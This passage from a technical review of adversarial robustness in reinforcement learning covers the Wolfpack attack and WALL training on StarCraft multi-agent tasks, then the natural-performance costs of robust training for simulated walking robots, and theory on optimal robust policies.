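Here o_k is the agent's observation, δ is a disturbance within the budget, and D measures how much the disturbance changes the output. For policies that choose actions at random, D can be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as in SA-PPO. For Q-learning, it is an ordinary distance between outputs. The penalty makes each agent's policy steadier, but it does not prepare the agent for a teammate that suddenly does the wrong thing.

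ROMANCE, a 2023 method by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, deals with that case directly. Its attacker can change the team's actions at no more than K steps in an episode, and after that the team acts undisturbed. Each attack forces one agent to take the action with the lowest Q^i. A team that trained against one such attacker might overfit to it, as agents can under RARL, so ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers and draws from it at random during training. It calls the procedure that fills the archive evolutionary generation of attackers (EGA). New attackers keep replacing those that do little damage or that behave too much like others. With n attackers in the archive, ROMANCE trains them to minimise

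$$\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \cdots + L_n}{n} - \alpha V$$

The loss L_j falls as attacker j does more damage. The term V, which has no equivalent in RAP, grows as the attackers' behaviour becomes more varied, and α sets the balance between variety and damage.

### The Wolfpack attack

Lee and colleagues argue that a team can learn to cope with attacks on one agent at a time because the others are free to help. Their attack therefore goes after the helpers, in the way they describe wolves hunting:

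1. A planner selects a time step t_init for the attack to begin.
2. The attacker draws one agent uniformly at random and replaces its action with the most harmful one.
3. It estimates which m of the other agents would change their behaviour most in response.
4. For the next t_WP steps, it replaces the actions of those m agents. The first victim acts freely again.
5. The attack ends, and the planner looks for the next moment until the attacker has made K_WP attacks.

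For each agent under attack, the most harmful action is the one that gives the lowest joint value while the others keep their original actions:

$$\tilde{a}^i = \arg\min_{a^i} Q^{tot}(s,a^i,\mathbf{a}^{-i})$$

The symbol **a**^−i stands for the actions of all agents except i. Lee and colleagues present the use of Q^tot as a difference from ROMANCE, whose attackers use Q^i. Under VDN and QMIX, however, both formulas give the same action, apart from ties, because the joint value never rises when an agent's own value falls. With these algorithms, the Wolfpack attack differs from ROMANCE in which agents it attacks and when.

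### Finding the helpers

The attacker cannot wait to see who helps, because it has to strike at the very next step. It predicts the response from the joint value function. The first strike lowers the joint value by

$$\Delta Q^{tot} = Q^{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q^{tot}(s,\tilde{\mathbf{a}})$$

where **ã** is the list of actions after the attack. The program then calculates how one learning step that tries to make up this loss would change the values of every other agent j:

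$$\tilde{Q}^j = Q^j - \alpha_{\text{lr}}\,\frac{\partial\Delta Q^{tot}}{\partial Q^j}$$

The learning rate α_lr sets the size of the step. The program uses these changed values only to choose victims. It turns the old and new values into probabilities with softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its value. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities measures how strongly agent j would respond, and the program picks the m agents with the largest divergence as the next victims.

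A diagram by Lee and colleagues shows a team of four agents in which agent 4 is the first victim and m = 2. The invented numbers below show how the calculation could then select agents 1 and 3. Each remaining agent has two actions, and for simplicity the learning step raises only the value of the action the agent currently prefers.

| Agent | Preferred action | Other action | Rise in preferred value | Probability of preferred action, before and after | KL divergence |
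|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heal, 1.2 | Move, 1.0 | 1.0 | 55% → 77% | 0.115 |
| 2 | Shoot, 3.0 | Move, 1.0 | 0.3 | 88% → 91% | 0.004 |
| 3 | Guard, 1.5 | Shoot, 1.0 | 0.8 | 62% → 79% | 0.069 |

Agent 2 hardly responds because it already strongly preferred shooting. Agents 1 and 3 had weaker preferences, so the attack on agent 4 shifts them toward healing and guarding. If the attack begins at step 6 and t_WP = 3, agent 4 takes a harmful action at step 6, and agents 1 and 3 take harmful actions at steps 7 to 9.

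That attack uses four steps. Over an episode, the total is

$$K = K_{\text{WP}} \times (t_{\text{WP}} + 1)$$

so two attacks of this length use K = 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 steps. The formula counts steps, however many agents the attacker controls at each. The two attacks change up to 2 × (1 + 3 × 2) = 14 individual actions, while an EGA attacker with the same K changes at most 8.

Lee and colleagues compared their selection rule, which is based on Q-values, with a simpler one on MMM, a map where each side has a flying medical unit, two heavily armoured soldiers and seven ordinary ones. In one battle, the first victim was agent 8. The simpler rule picked the four agents whose observations were closest to the victim's. It missed agent 10, the medical unit, and agent 2, a soldier moving up to guard the victim, and these two saved agent 8. The Q-value rule picked both of them, along with two soldiers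 who were shooting at the victim's attackers, and agent 8 died.

### Choosing the moment

An attack does more damage in the middle of a fight than while the armies are still approaching each other. Lee and colleagues measure the damage of an attack that starts at step t by adding up the drop in the joint value over all its steps:

$$\Delta Q^{\text{WP}}_t = \sum_{l=t}^{t+t_{\text{WP}}}\Delta Q^{tot}_l$$

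Measuring this for every possible starting step would require a great many extra battles. Instead, the program trains a Transformer, the kind of sequence-processing network behind most language models, to predict the next state and the agents' next observations from recorded battles. It can then simulate the attack and calculate the expected drop without running the game. The drops predicted for the next L = 20 starting steps determine the probability of attacking now:

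$$P_t = \frac{\exp\left(\hat{\Delta}Q^{\text{WP}}_t/T\right)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+L-1}\exp\left(\hat{\Delta}Q^{\text{WP}}_l/T\right)}$$

Hats mark predicted values. The lower the temperature T, the more strictly the attacker keeps to the most harmful moment. With only three candidate steps, and a predicted drop of 4 for attacking now and 2 for each of the others, the probability of attacking now is 96 per cent at T = 0.5 and 38 per cent at T = 10. If all 20 steps have the same predicted drop, the probability is 5 per cent.

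Simulating an attack at every step is slow, so Lee and colleagues trained a second Transformer to estimate the drop directly from past states and used it for evaluation. They list the extra computation as a limitation and suggest that a simpler recurrent network could replace the Transformer.

### Training under attack

WALL starts with a team that has already trained for 1 million steps with plain QMIX, and trains it for another 3 million with the Wolfpack attack running. At each step:

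1. Each agent picks the action with its highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one for exploration.
2. The planner computes the probability of starting an attack, and the program draws at random whether one begins.
3. If an attack is in progress, the attacker replaces the actions of its current victims.
4. The game carries out the resulting actions and returns the reward and the next state.

After each episode, the program updates the agents' networks and the mixing network together on a batch of 32 recorded episodes. It minimises the usual loss of deep Q-learning, applied to the joint value:

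$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_t + \gamma\max_{\mathbf{a}'}Q^{tot}_{\theta^-}(s_{t+1},\mathbf{a}') - Q^{tot}_\theta(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right)^2\right]$$

θ stands for the current weights and θ⁻ for a slowly changing copy that keeps the target steady. The program then updates the planner. Because the rewards come from battles under attack, actions that still work when a helper fails gain value.

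WALL's attacker improves as the joint value function and the planner become more accurate, but it will miss any weakness that the joint value function does not capture. Unlike ATLA, WALL does not alternate between training the agent and training the adversary, because it has no adversary network that learns by reinforcement.

Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Yuan and colleagues that learning under such an attacker converges to the best policy. The proof assumes a fixed attacker, but WALL's attacker changes whenever the joint value function does, so the guarantee does not cover the training loop as a whole.

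Some recorded battles suggest that everyone in a WALL team learns to stand in for a missing helper. On 8m, where eight soldiers fight eight others, wounded members of a plain QMIX team fall back while healthier ones move forward. When the Wolfpack attack disabled the healthier soldiers for three steps, the first victim died under concentrated fire and the team lost. Under the same attack, the WALL team spread out to disperse the enemy's fire, and soldiers the attacker had not chosen moved up to guard the victim.

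### Win rates on six maps

Lee and colleagues tested WALL on six SMAC maps with 3 to 10 units on each side. Both sides have the same types of unit except on 3s_vs_3z, where three long-range units fight three short-range ones. They compared WALL with plain QMIX, ERNIE, ROMANCE, team versions of RARL and RAP, and QMIX trained under random attacks, in which the steps, agents and actions are picked by chance. K was the same for all attacks on a given map. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over the six maps and five seeds.

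| Training method | No attack | Random attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| QMIX with random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Under the Wolfpack attack, plain QMIX loses 60 per cent of its natural win rate, ROMANCE 39 per cent and WALL 6 per cent. WALL's win rate under this attack is 34 points higher than ROMANCE's, but WALL trained on the attack and ROMANCE did not. The EGA attack is a better test of whether WALL's protection carries over to other attacks. ROMANCE trained on EGA, yet WALL still wins more often on all six maps, by 1 to 9 points. This evidence is limited because the two attacks are similar, since both make agents take low-value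 actions for a limited number of steps.

Training against random attacks protected teams from Wolfpack better than training against ROMANCE's archive of trained attackers, and it did not lower the natural win rate. The comparison is noisy because the random-attack teams varied a great deal from seed to seed. On 3m, a battle of three soldiers against three, they won 57 per cent of battles under Wolfpack, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

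WALL's advantage over ROMANCE also varies widely between maps. On 3s_vs_3z, ROMANCE already wins 98.6 per cent of battles under Wolfpack, which leaves WALL almost no room to improve. On 8m, ROMANCE wins 28.6 per cent and WALL wins 83.6 per cent. On MMM, they win 48.8 and 95.0 per cent respectively.

Part of the Wolfpack attack's strength comes from controlling several agents at once. On MMM it controls four in each follow-up step, so it can change 26 actions in an episode in which EGA changes 8. The comparison is more even on the two smallest maps, where m = 1 and both attacks control one agent at a time. On 3m, Wolfpack reduced plain QMIX to 31.0 per cent, while EGA reduced it to 66.5 per cent, so the choice of victim and moment matters a lot. On 3s_vs_3z, EGA did more damage, reducing QMIX to 72.4 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent under Wolfpack.

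EGA was also the more damaging attack on WALL itself on five of the six maps, all except 8m. WALL still leads when each method's score on a map is its lowest under any of the three attacks, averaging 91.5 per cent against 57.8 for ROMANCE and 37.4 for plain QMIX.

### Natural win rates near the ceiling

WALL shows no loss of natural performance in these tests. Its natural win rate of 99.4 per cent is slightly above plain QMIX's 98.7, but the difference is about as large as the variation between seeds.

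A moderate loss in natural performance would have been hard to detect on these maps, because plain QMIX wins at least 97.6 per cent of battles on each, and a win counts the same however many soldiers survive. A team that became slower or more cautious under WALL could still win nearly every battle. A loss or a gain would show more clearly on a harder map, where plain QMIX wins perhaps two battles in three.

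RARL and RAP did lose natural performance, by 6.2 and 4.0 points. Much of RARL's loss comes from 1c3s5z, a battle of nine units against nine, where its natural win rate was 84.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 33.7 points. One failed run out of five would produce a similar spread, so RARL's lower average may reflect an occasional failed run more than a loss in every run.

### Results with VDN and QPLEX

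Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with the other two ways of forming the joint value, keeping WALL's settings unchanged. With QPLEX, the averages were:

| Training method | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QPLEX | 98.4 | 57.2 | 33.1 |
| ROMANCE | 96.8 | 85.6 | 50.8 |
| WALL | 99.2 | 93.2 | 92.6 |

The paper reports an average of 50.8 per cent for ROMANCE under Wolfpack, but this appears to be an error, since ROMANCE's results for the six maps average 57.3 per cent. With the corrected average, WALL's lead is 35 points, almost exactly what it was with QMIX. Plain QPLEX is more fragile than plain QMIX under both attacks, so its richer joint value function did not make the team more robust.

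With VDN, the win rate under Wolfpack was 44.1 per cent for the plain algorithm, 57.9 per cent for ROMANCE and 91.0 per cent for WALL. WALL's natural win rate was 99.2 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent for plain VDN. About three quarters of that gain comes from 1c3s5z, the only map where plain VDN had much room to improve. On 3m, however, VDN teams trained under random attacks won 94.5 per cent of battles under random attack, compared with 86.0 per cent for WALL teams, and ROMANCE did slightly better than WALL under EGA.

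### Which parts of the attack matter

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of the attack by changing one part at a time on 8m and MMM, the maps where WALL's lead was largest. They trained a new WALL team under each changed attack and tested it against the standard attack.

Choosing the follow-up victims by the similarity of their observations, or starting the attack at random steps, made the attack weaker and the resulting team less robust. On MMM, choosing the first victim to maximize damage made the attack slightly stronger, but teams that trained under it were less robust than teams whose first victim was random. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because a team whose first victim is always the same kind of agent gets little practice with other cases. RAP uses a population of adversaries for the same reason.

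Attacks can also be too weak or too strong for training. On 8m, teams learned best when the attacker controlled three follow-up agents. With one, the team was less robust, and with four, learning deteriorated because too few agents were left to respond. The number of attacks per episode had the same effect on 8m, where two was best, but MMM teams could learn from four. Follow-up attacks of three steps were best on both maps. A temperature of 0.5 worked better than lower or higher values, because very low temperatures concentrated the attacks on the same few moments and high ones often wasted attack steps.

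These searches give WALL an advantage in the main comparison. Lee and colleagues chose its settings by how well the trained teams withstood the standard Wolfpack attack, while the competing methods kept the settings their authors recommended. WALL also trained under heavier attacks than it faced in the tests. On 8m and MMM, for example, the attacker had twice as many attack steps in training as in testing.

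### Were the attackers fitted to each defended team?

An attacker needs a joint value function to find which actions do harm, which agents will help a teammate under attack, and when to strike. If that function comes from a different team, the attacker may target the wrong helpers, because a WALL team that spreads out and shares guard duty may respond to the first strike in a way the function does not predict.

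Lee and colleagues write that they trained the test attackers on independent seeds so that every team faced attacks it had not met. According to the appendix, the attackers in the VDN and QPLEX experiments used the same learning algorithm as the teams. Lee and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendix, fitting a new attacker to each finished team. For EGA, they describe drawing one attacker at random from the archive for evaluation, which tests the team against a typical attacker rather than the most damaging one. In the ATLA experiments, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues trained at least a hundred adversaries against each finished agent and reported the lowest return.

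WALL's 93.4 per cent win rate was therefore measured against new examples of a kind of attack the team had trained against. An attacker trained against the finished WALL team could lower that rate. So could a different kind of attack, such as the one in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which targets the interaction between teammates.

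## How much natural performance does the training cost?

Without attack, WALL's teams won as many battles as ordinary teams did, but they played on maps that ordinary teams nearly always win. A loss of performance is easier to detect with the walking robots. Two studies of training against falsified readings used the same four robots but got very different results. In the later study, defended agents earned 32 to 72 per cent less reward than ordinary agents when nobody attacked. In the earlier one, ATLA's agents did between 30 per cent worse and 41 per cent better than ordinary agents, depending on which version of ATLA is compared with which ordinary agent.

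### Large losses under pure worst-case training

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports the large losses. It compares standard policy optimisation, which maximises the natural return, with worst-case policy optimisation, which optimises only the max-min objective. It uses the same budgets as the ATLA paper and tests six attacks, including two learned ones, SA-RL and PA-AD. The attacked return in the table is the lowest across all six.

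| Robot | Natural return, standard | Natural return, worst-case | Change | Attacked return, standard | Attacked return, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 ± 638 | 2,101 ± 588 | −32% | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 ± 22 | 2,095 ± 983 | −55% | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 ± 526 | 1,412 ± 99 | −72% | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 ± 1,308 | 1,709 ± 564 | −68% | −3,107 | 1,648 |

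The paper prints 56 per cent for Walker2d, but its returns give 55.

Worst-case training clearly protects these agents. On Ant, the strongest attack lowers the defended agent's return by about 4 per cent, while it pushes the ordinary agent's return far below zero. But the defended agent had little return to lose, since even without an attack it earned less than a third of what the ordinary agent did. On Hopper, the defended agent's return under attack is 1,001, which is about what the robot would get for standing still.

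Oddly, the defended Hopper in the same experiments earned 3,156 under the critic attack, about 50% more than it earned with no attack. ATLA's version without memory showed a similar pattern in 2021, earning 2,559 on true readings and 3,497 under the critic attack. An agent trained almost entirely on falsified readings may handle true ones less well, so its natural return can understate what it has learned to do.

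Li, Lv and colleagues attribute the loss in natural performance to training that gets stuck at robust but mediocre policies. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength to avoid this.

### ATLA against two baselines

The natural returns that Zhang and colleagues published with ATLA in 2021 suggest a much smaller loss of natural performance. The table shows each as a percentage change from an ordinary agent's natural return.

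| Defended agent | Ordinary agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA with LSTM and regulariser | Plain PPO | +4 | −14 | −6 | −13 |
| ATLA with LSTM and regulariser | PPO with LSTM | +8 | +38 | −6 | +10 |
| ATLA with LSTM | PPO with LSTM | +14 | +41 | −1 | +3 |
| ATLA without memory | Plain PPO | −19 | −30 | −14 | −24 |
| SA-PPO | Plain PPO | +17 | 0 | −25 | −49 |

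The top two rows describe the same defended agents. On Walker2d, the full method earned 3,842, which is 14 per cent less than plain PPO's 4,472 but 38 per cent more than the 2,785 earned by PPO with an LSTM. That gain is due more to the weak baseline than to ATLA. Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller search for good training settings for PPO with an LSTM than for plain PPO, and on three of the robots they trained the LSTM version for 2 million steps, compared with 5 million for ATLA. They note that longer training may slightly raise plain PPO's natural return. The gain disappears on Ant, the only robot on which every agent trained for the same number of steps, 10 million.

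When choosing an agent for a robot that nobody will attack, the right comparison is between ATLA and the best ordinary agent, which on Walker2d and HalfCheetah is plain PPO by a wide margin. Isolating the effect of the adversary requires keeping the network the same, as in the third and fourth rows. Without memory, training against the adversary lowers natural performance by 14 to 30 per cent, even though ATLA trained for two and a half times as many steps on three of the robots. With memory, it barely lowers performance on Ant and appears to improve it on the other robots.

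Memory could plausibly explain this difference. An agent without memory must respond to a reading the same way whether or not the reading is false, so any caution it learns under attack carries over to normal conditions. An agent that remembers earlier readings can run at full speed when the readings are consistent with each other. Because the training times were unequal, it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from memory.

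Differences between the undefended agents explain little of the disagreement between the ATLA paper and Li, Lv and colleagues. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, these agents earned within 6 per cent of each other in the two studies. The defended agents differed much more. On Ant, the full ATLA agent earned 5,359, while the worst-case agent from Li, Lv and colleagues earned 1,709. Only on HalfCheetah did the undefended agents differ substantially, with plain PPO earning 7,117 in the ATLA paper and the standard agent earning 5,048 in the other study four years later. Against that weaker agent, ATLA's 6,157 would be a gain of 22 per cent instead of a loss of 13 per cent.

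The method that lost more natural performance was not more robust, either. The full ATLA agent has the higher attacked return on all four robots, for example 4,806 against 1,079 on HalfCheetah, although it never faced PA-AD in those tests. One possible reason for the gap is that ATLA's adversary is updated only once per turn, so it may be much weaker than the strongest adversary, which worst-case optimisation requires. The full ATLA agent also has a memory and a smoothness penalty. Running both methods in the same code would show which of these differences matters.

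### The weight of the smoothness penalty

Without attack, SA-PPO earns 49 per cent less than plain PPO on HalfCheetah, in large part because of how Zhang and colleagues set the weight of its penalty. They tried weights from one millionth to 1, trained 21 agents at each, and kept the weight whose median agent had the highest worst-case return, without considering natural return. On HalfCheetah, the agent selected this way earns 3,632 without attack and still earns 3,028 under the strongest attack.

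On Hopper, SA-PPO's natural return was 17 per cent above plain PPO's at the chosen weight of 0.03, and 55 per cent below it at a weight of 1. The method, robot and baseline were the same in both cases, so a figure for SA-PPO's effect on natural return means little without the weight. A designer who cares about normal operation could use another selection rule, such as taking the most robust agent that loses no more than 10 per cent of its natural return.

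Adding the penalty to ATLA with LSTM reduced the natural return by 2 to 6 per cent on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but raised it by 7 per cent on HalfCheetah.

### One agent out of 21

The ATLA paper measures both natural and attacked returns over 50 episodes of the median agent out of 21. On Hopper, the full method scores 124 points (4 per cent) higher than plain PPO, with a standard error of about 114, so the true difference could easily be zero. The loss of 960 points on HalfCheetah is about eight standard errors, which is too large to be explained by a few unlucky episodes.

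Those standard errors leave out the other 20 agents. An agent that ranks in the middle for robustness could rank near the top or bottom of the 21 for natural return, and the same applies to the ordinary agent it is compared with.

Natural performance also depends on when training stops. After two fifths of its training, the full ATLA agent for Hopper had a natural return of 1,161, which is 63 per cent below plain PPO. After four fifths, its return was 3,569, or 13 per cent above plain PPO, and it finished at 3,291. The Walker2d agent's return was nearly as erratic, falling from 3,506 to 2,203 between two fifths and three fifths of training before recovering to 3,842.

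Most of the losses that Li, Lv and colleagues measured are too large for such explanations. On HalfCheetah, the scores of 1,412 ± 99 and 5,048 ± 526 are far from overlapping. Their Hopper result is less certain, because the gap of 980 points is only about one and a half times the spread of either agent's scores.

### How often must attacks happen for the defence to pay?

A loss of natural return may be worth accepting if attacks are frequent enough. Suppose a share p of all episodes comes under the strongest attack and the rest are normal. If the defence costs L in a normal episode and saves G in an attacked one, the two agents earn the same average return when

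$$p = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

For the worst-case HalfCheetah agent, the loss without an attack (L) is 5,048 − 1,412 = 3,636, and the gain under attack (G) is 1,079 + 213 = 1,292. The defence therefore improves average performance only if more than 74 per cent of episodes are under attack. The table gives this break-even share for both studies, with plain PPO as the baseline for ATLA.

| Robot | Worst-case optimisation | ATLA with LSTM and regulariser |
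|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 52% | 0% |
| Walker2d | 73% | 23% |
| Ant | 44% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 74% | 15% |

Few robots would be under attack in half of their episodes. A break-even share of 7 per cent is more plausible, and on Hopper the ATLA agent is at least as good with or without attacks. But the calculation considers only return. If one fall wrecks an expensive machine, the defence is worthwhile at a much lower share of attacked episodes.

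In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) asked whether adversarial training benefits robots overall, testing newer training techniques on automated driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. The techniques improved the tradeoff somewhat, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Gesture recognition is a classification task with no reward to maximise, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

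### Seventeen robust methods in one library

A more recent comparison is more favorable to robust training. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 robust algorithms, including ATLA and RARL, a common interface. Their main test ran 14 of these and six ordinary algorithms under 220 altered conditions, such as stronger gravity, a changed body or weaker motors, with five training seeds per method. They converted returns to a scale on which 0 is usually a random policy and 100 a strong reference policy. On Hopper, one point equals about 33 units of return.

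None of the 220 conditions is the unaltered task, so the averages do not measure natural return directly. The mildest level is close to it, with gravity, for example, only 10 per cent too strong or too weak. The robust methods outscored the ordinary ones by an average of 10.3 points at that level and 5.1 points at the most severe level. If robust training generally halved natural return, the robust methods should have trailed at the mildest level.

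These averages mix very different methods. Some learn only from recorded data, and others use no adversary. Domain randomisation, for instance, varies the simulator's physics at random from episode to episode. The most relevant group has three members: ATLA, ATLA with LSTM and regulariser, and a method that rewrites recorded experience to remove misleading correlations. This group scored 5.5 points more than the algorithms its members build on (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 8.3) and 9.5 points more than the average of all six ordinary algorithms, so the choice of baseline makes a large difference here too.

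Like the ATLA paper, Chen and colleagues trained ATLA for longer than PPO, and their learning curves show PPO still making useful progress in the second half of its 2 million steps. Some of ATLA's advantage may therefore come from longer training.

In separate tests on Hopper, Chen and colleagues disturbed one part of the control loop at a time. ATLA with LSTM and regulariser, which trains against disturbed observations but not disturbed actions, led the online methods on both. SAC with domain randomisation led on changed physics and on delays. The only adversarial attack on observations was a gradient attack with budgets of 0.02 and 0.05, below the 0.075 that ATLA trains with. The paper says this attack requires a network without memory, so it is unclear how well it tested an agent with an LSTM. In a test that combined several disturbances drawn from a real humanoid project, delaying the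 Hopper's actions by one or two steps of 8 milliseconds was enough to remove about two thirds of the score.

Chen and colleagues trained ATLA and PPO for the same total number of simulator steps on two simulated tasks with commercial robots, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid walks and a Franka arm opens a drawer. They measured safety as well as performance. On the drawer task, PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6 per cent success rate of SPiDR, a method that also penalises unsafe outcomes. But PPO exceeded the allowed strain on the arm's joints in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes. Only the methods with explicit safety limits did well on both measures in both tasks, and ATLA has no such limits. A comparison of natural returns would not show this strain or any reduction in it.

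### Cooperation and robustness in teams

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams that cooperate well in normal conditions also perform well when conditions are disturbed. They ran 82,620 experiments across 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids. They trained teams with no adversary, varying one training setting at a time, such as the learning rate or network size. They then froze the teams and measured their returns under 13 kinds of disturbance, including random noise, calculated attacks and learned adversaries. The disturbances affected the observations or actions of one agent or all agents.

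Under mild disturbances, the teams with the best natural returns also tended to have the best disturbed returns. The link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage.

Li, Mao and colleagues define robustness as the return under disturbance, not as the share of the return that survives, which explains part of this pattern. If two teams earn 100 and 60, and a mild disturbance reduces each return by 5 per cent, they earn 95 and 57. The first team then counts as more robust, even though both lost the same share. A severe attack might leave them with 10 and 20, reversing the order. The study therefore gives good reason to tune a team for ordinary performance when only small errors are likely, but it does not establish that learning to cooperate makes a team harder to disrupt.

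Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Teams that coped with altered actions often failed when their observations were wrong or the environment changed, and teams that coped with small disturbances to every agent could fail when a single agent suffered a large one. Giving up natural performance to protect against altered actions, as in WALL's setting, may therefore provide no protection against false observations.

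Training settings had a large effect. Letting the value network learn faster than the policy often helped, as did saving the best version of a team instead of the last. Sharing one network among all agents often hurt performance, especially where their jobs differed. With the best settings for each task, natural return rose by 53 per cent on average and disturbed return by 35 per cent. *Resilience*, the return a team earns after a disturbance has ended and left it in a bad position, rose by 60 per cent. These gains are somewhat inflated because Li, Mao and colleagues picked the settings by their combined score on the same three measures.

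The settings chosen on these undefended teams also helped ERNIE, the team method with a smoothness penalty. Compared with its default settings, they raised its natural return by 89 per cent and its disturbed return by 66 per cent. These figures do not show how much natural return ERNIE loses relative to an undefended team. But the change of settings moved natural return by more than most of the losses measured on the robots, so a defence with poorly chosen settings can seem to lose a lot of natural return for reasons unrelated to its adversary.

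## Is the loss of natural performance unavoidable?

Walking robots trained purely for the worst case lost 32 to 72 per cent of their natural return. This may be because a policy that does well under attack has to do worse without one, or because some policy does well in both conditions and training fails to find it. Theoretical results support both explanations, and they differ mainly in whether an attack can change which action is best.

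### A problem with no best policy

In an ordinary MDP, there is always one policy that is best from every state at once. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no such policy if the agent reacts only to its latest observation. An *optimal robust policy* π* would need the highest worst-case value in every state:

$$\tilde{V}^{\pi^*}(s) = \max_{\pi}\tilde{V}^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

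Ṽ^π(s) is the return from state s when policy π faces its own worst adversary.

When an adversary controls what the agent observes, there may be no policy that is best in every state. In a small invented example, an agent stands at place A or place B and makes one move. Moving left at A or right at B earns 1, and any other move earns nothing. The adversary can report either place to the agent, wherever it is. Always moving left guarantees 1 at A, and always moving right guarantees 1 at B, but no policy guarantees both because the agent cannot tell the places apart.

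The loss of natural return in this example can also be calculated exactly. Suppose half of all episodes start at each place, and the agent moves left with probability x when it is shown A and with a lower probability y when it is shown B. Its average natural return is (1 + x − y)/2. The worst adversary always reports the wrong place, which reduces the average return to (1 − x + y)/2. The two returns add up to 1, so any increase in return under attack lowers natural return by the same amount.

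### When attacks never change the best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, reached the opposite conclusion by adding an assumption. They assume that every false reading the adversary may show has the same best action as the true state:

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat{s},a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every } \hat{s}\in B(s)$$

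Under this assumption, the best ordinary policy (whose Q-function is Q*) is also the optimal robust policy, so robustness does not reduce natural performance.

This agreement follows almost entirely from the assumption. If the true state and every observation the attacker is allowed to show have the same optimal action, an optimal agent takes that action whatever it is shown, so its return under attack equals its natural return. No other policy can do better under attack, because none has a higher natural return and an attack never raises a policy's return. The main question is how often the assumption holds.

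Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that false readings leave the best action unchanged, and argue that this fails only in rare states. They prove that every such state lies within the attack budget of either a state where two actions tie for best or a point where Q* is discontinuous. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, builds the assumption into its model, the *intrinsic state-adversarial MDP*, by permitting only false readings that satisfy it. The paper treats the difference between this model and the SA-MDP as negligible in complex tasks.

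The exceptions may be less rare than this suggests. The 2024 paper estimates their volume at around ε^d, where d is the number of readings. That is right if ties occur at isolated points, but if the best action is "left" in one region of states and "right" in the next, the boundary between them is normally a whole surface. With 11 readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a budget of 0.05, the states within reach of a single point fill one hundred-billionth of the space, while those within reach of a flat boundary through the middle fill 10 per cent. An agent may also spend much of its time near such a boundary, as a robot does when it balances a pole.

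When two actions are worth almost the same, choosing the wrong one loses little, but these losses can add up. If each wrong choice loses up to 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an attack at every step could reduce the discounted return by up to 10. Near a jump in value, such as the edge of a cliff, a single wrong choice can be disastrous.

The assumption that an attack leaves the best action unchanged is most convincing for Atari, where changing each pixel by one brightness level doesn't move the ball or paddles. It fails in the ATLA paper's gridworld, where the adversary can report a neighbouring cell with a different best move. The walking robots are harder to classify because the 2024 theory covers agents that choose from a finite list of actions, while a robot's best torque usually shifts a little with every change in its sensor readings. Taken literally, the assumption would rule out nearly every attack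 on these robots.

### Small average errors and large weaknesses

Ordinary training doesn't produce robust agents, though it should if the best ordinary policy is robust. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to standard algorithms keeping only the average error in the Q-values small, which still allows large errors in a few places.

Suppose the state is one reading between 0 and 1, and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.05. A network picks the right action everywhere except in ten intervals, each 0.0002 wide, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. It is wrong in only 0.2 per cent of states, so its natural return is hardly reduced. But every state is within 0.05 of one of these intervals, so the attacker can always cause a wrong action. Limiting the largest error instead of the average error removes the intervals, except near points where the right action changes.

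Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore trains a deep Q-network on an approximation of its largest error. It is based on this update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s')} Q\left(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat{s},a')\right)\right]$$

The agent picks the action that looks best in the false state ŝ, and the update uses that action's value in the true state s′. If the assumption holds, Q* satisfies this equation. But repeating this update doesn't always reduce the error, whereas repeating the update for a fixed policy's worst-case value does. So training may not reach a robust and efficient policy even where one exists.

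### Robust policies that training cannot leave

In December 2025, Li, Lv and colleagues argued that the large losses they had measured occur because training can miss a good robust policy even when one exists. They accept that the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one in most practical tasks, but they prove that both ordinary and worst-case training only approach a *stationary point*, a policy where the gradient is zero and small changes bring no further improvement. Worst-case training tends to stop at stationary points that are robust but perform poorly.

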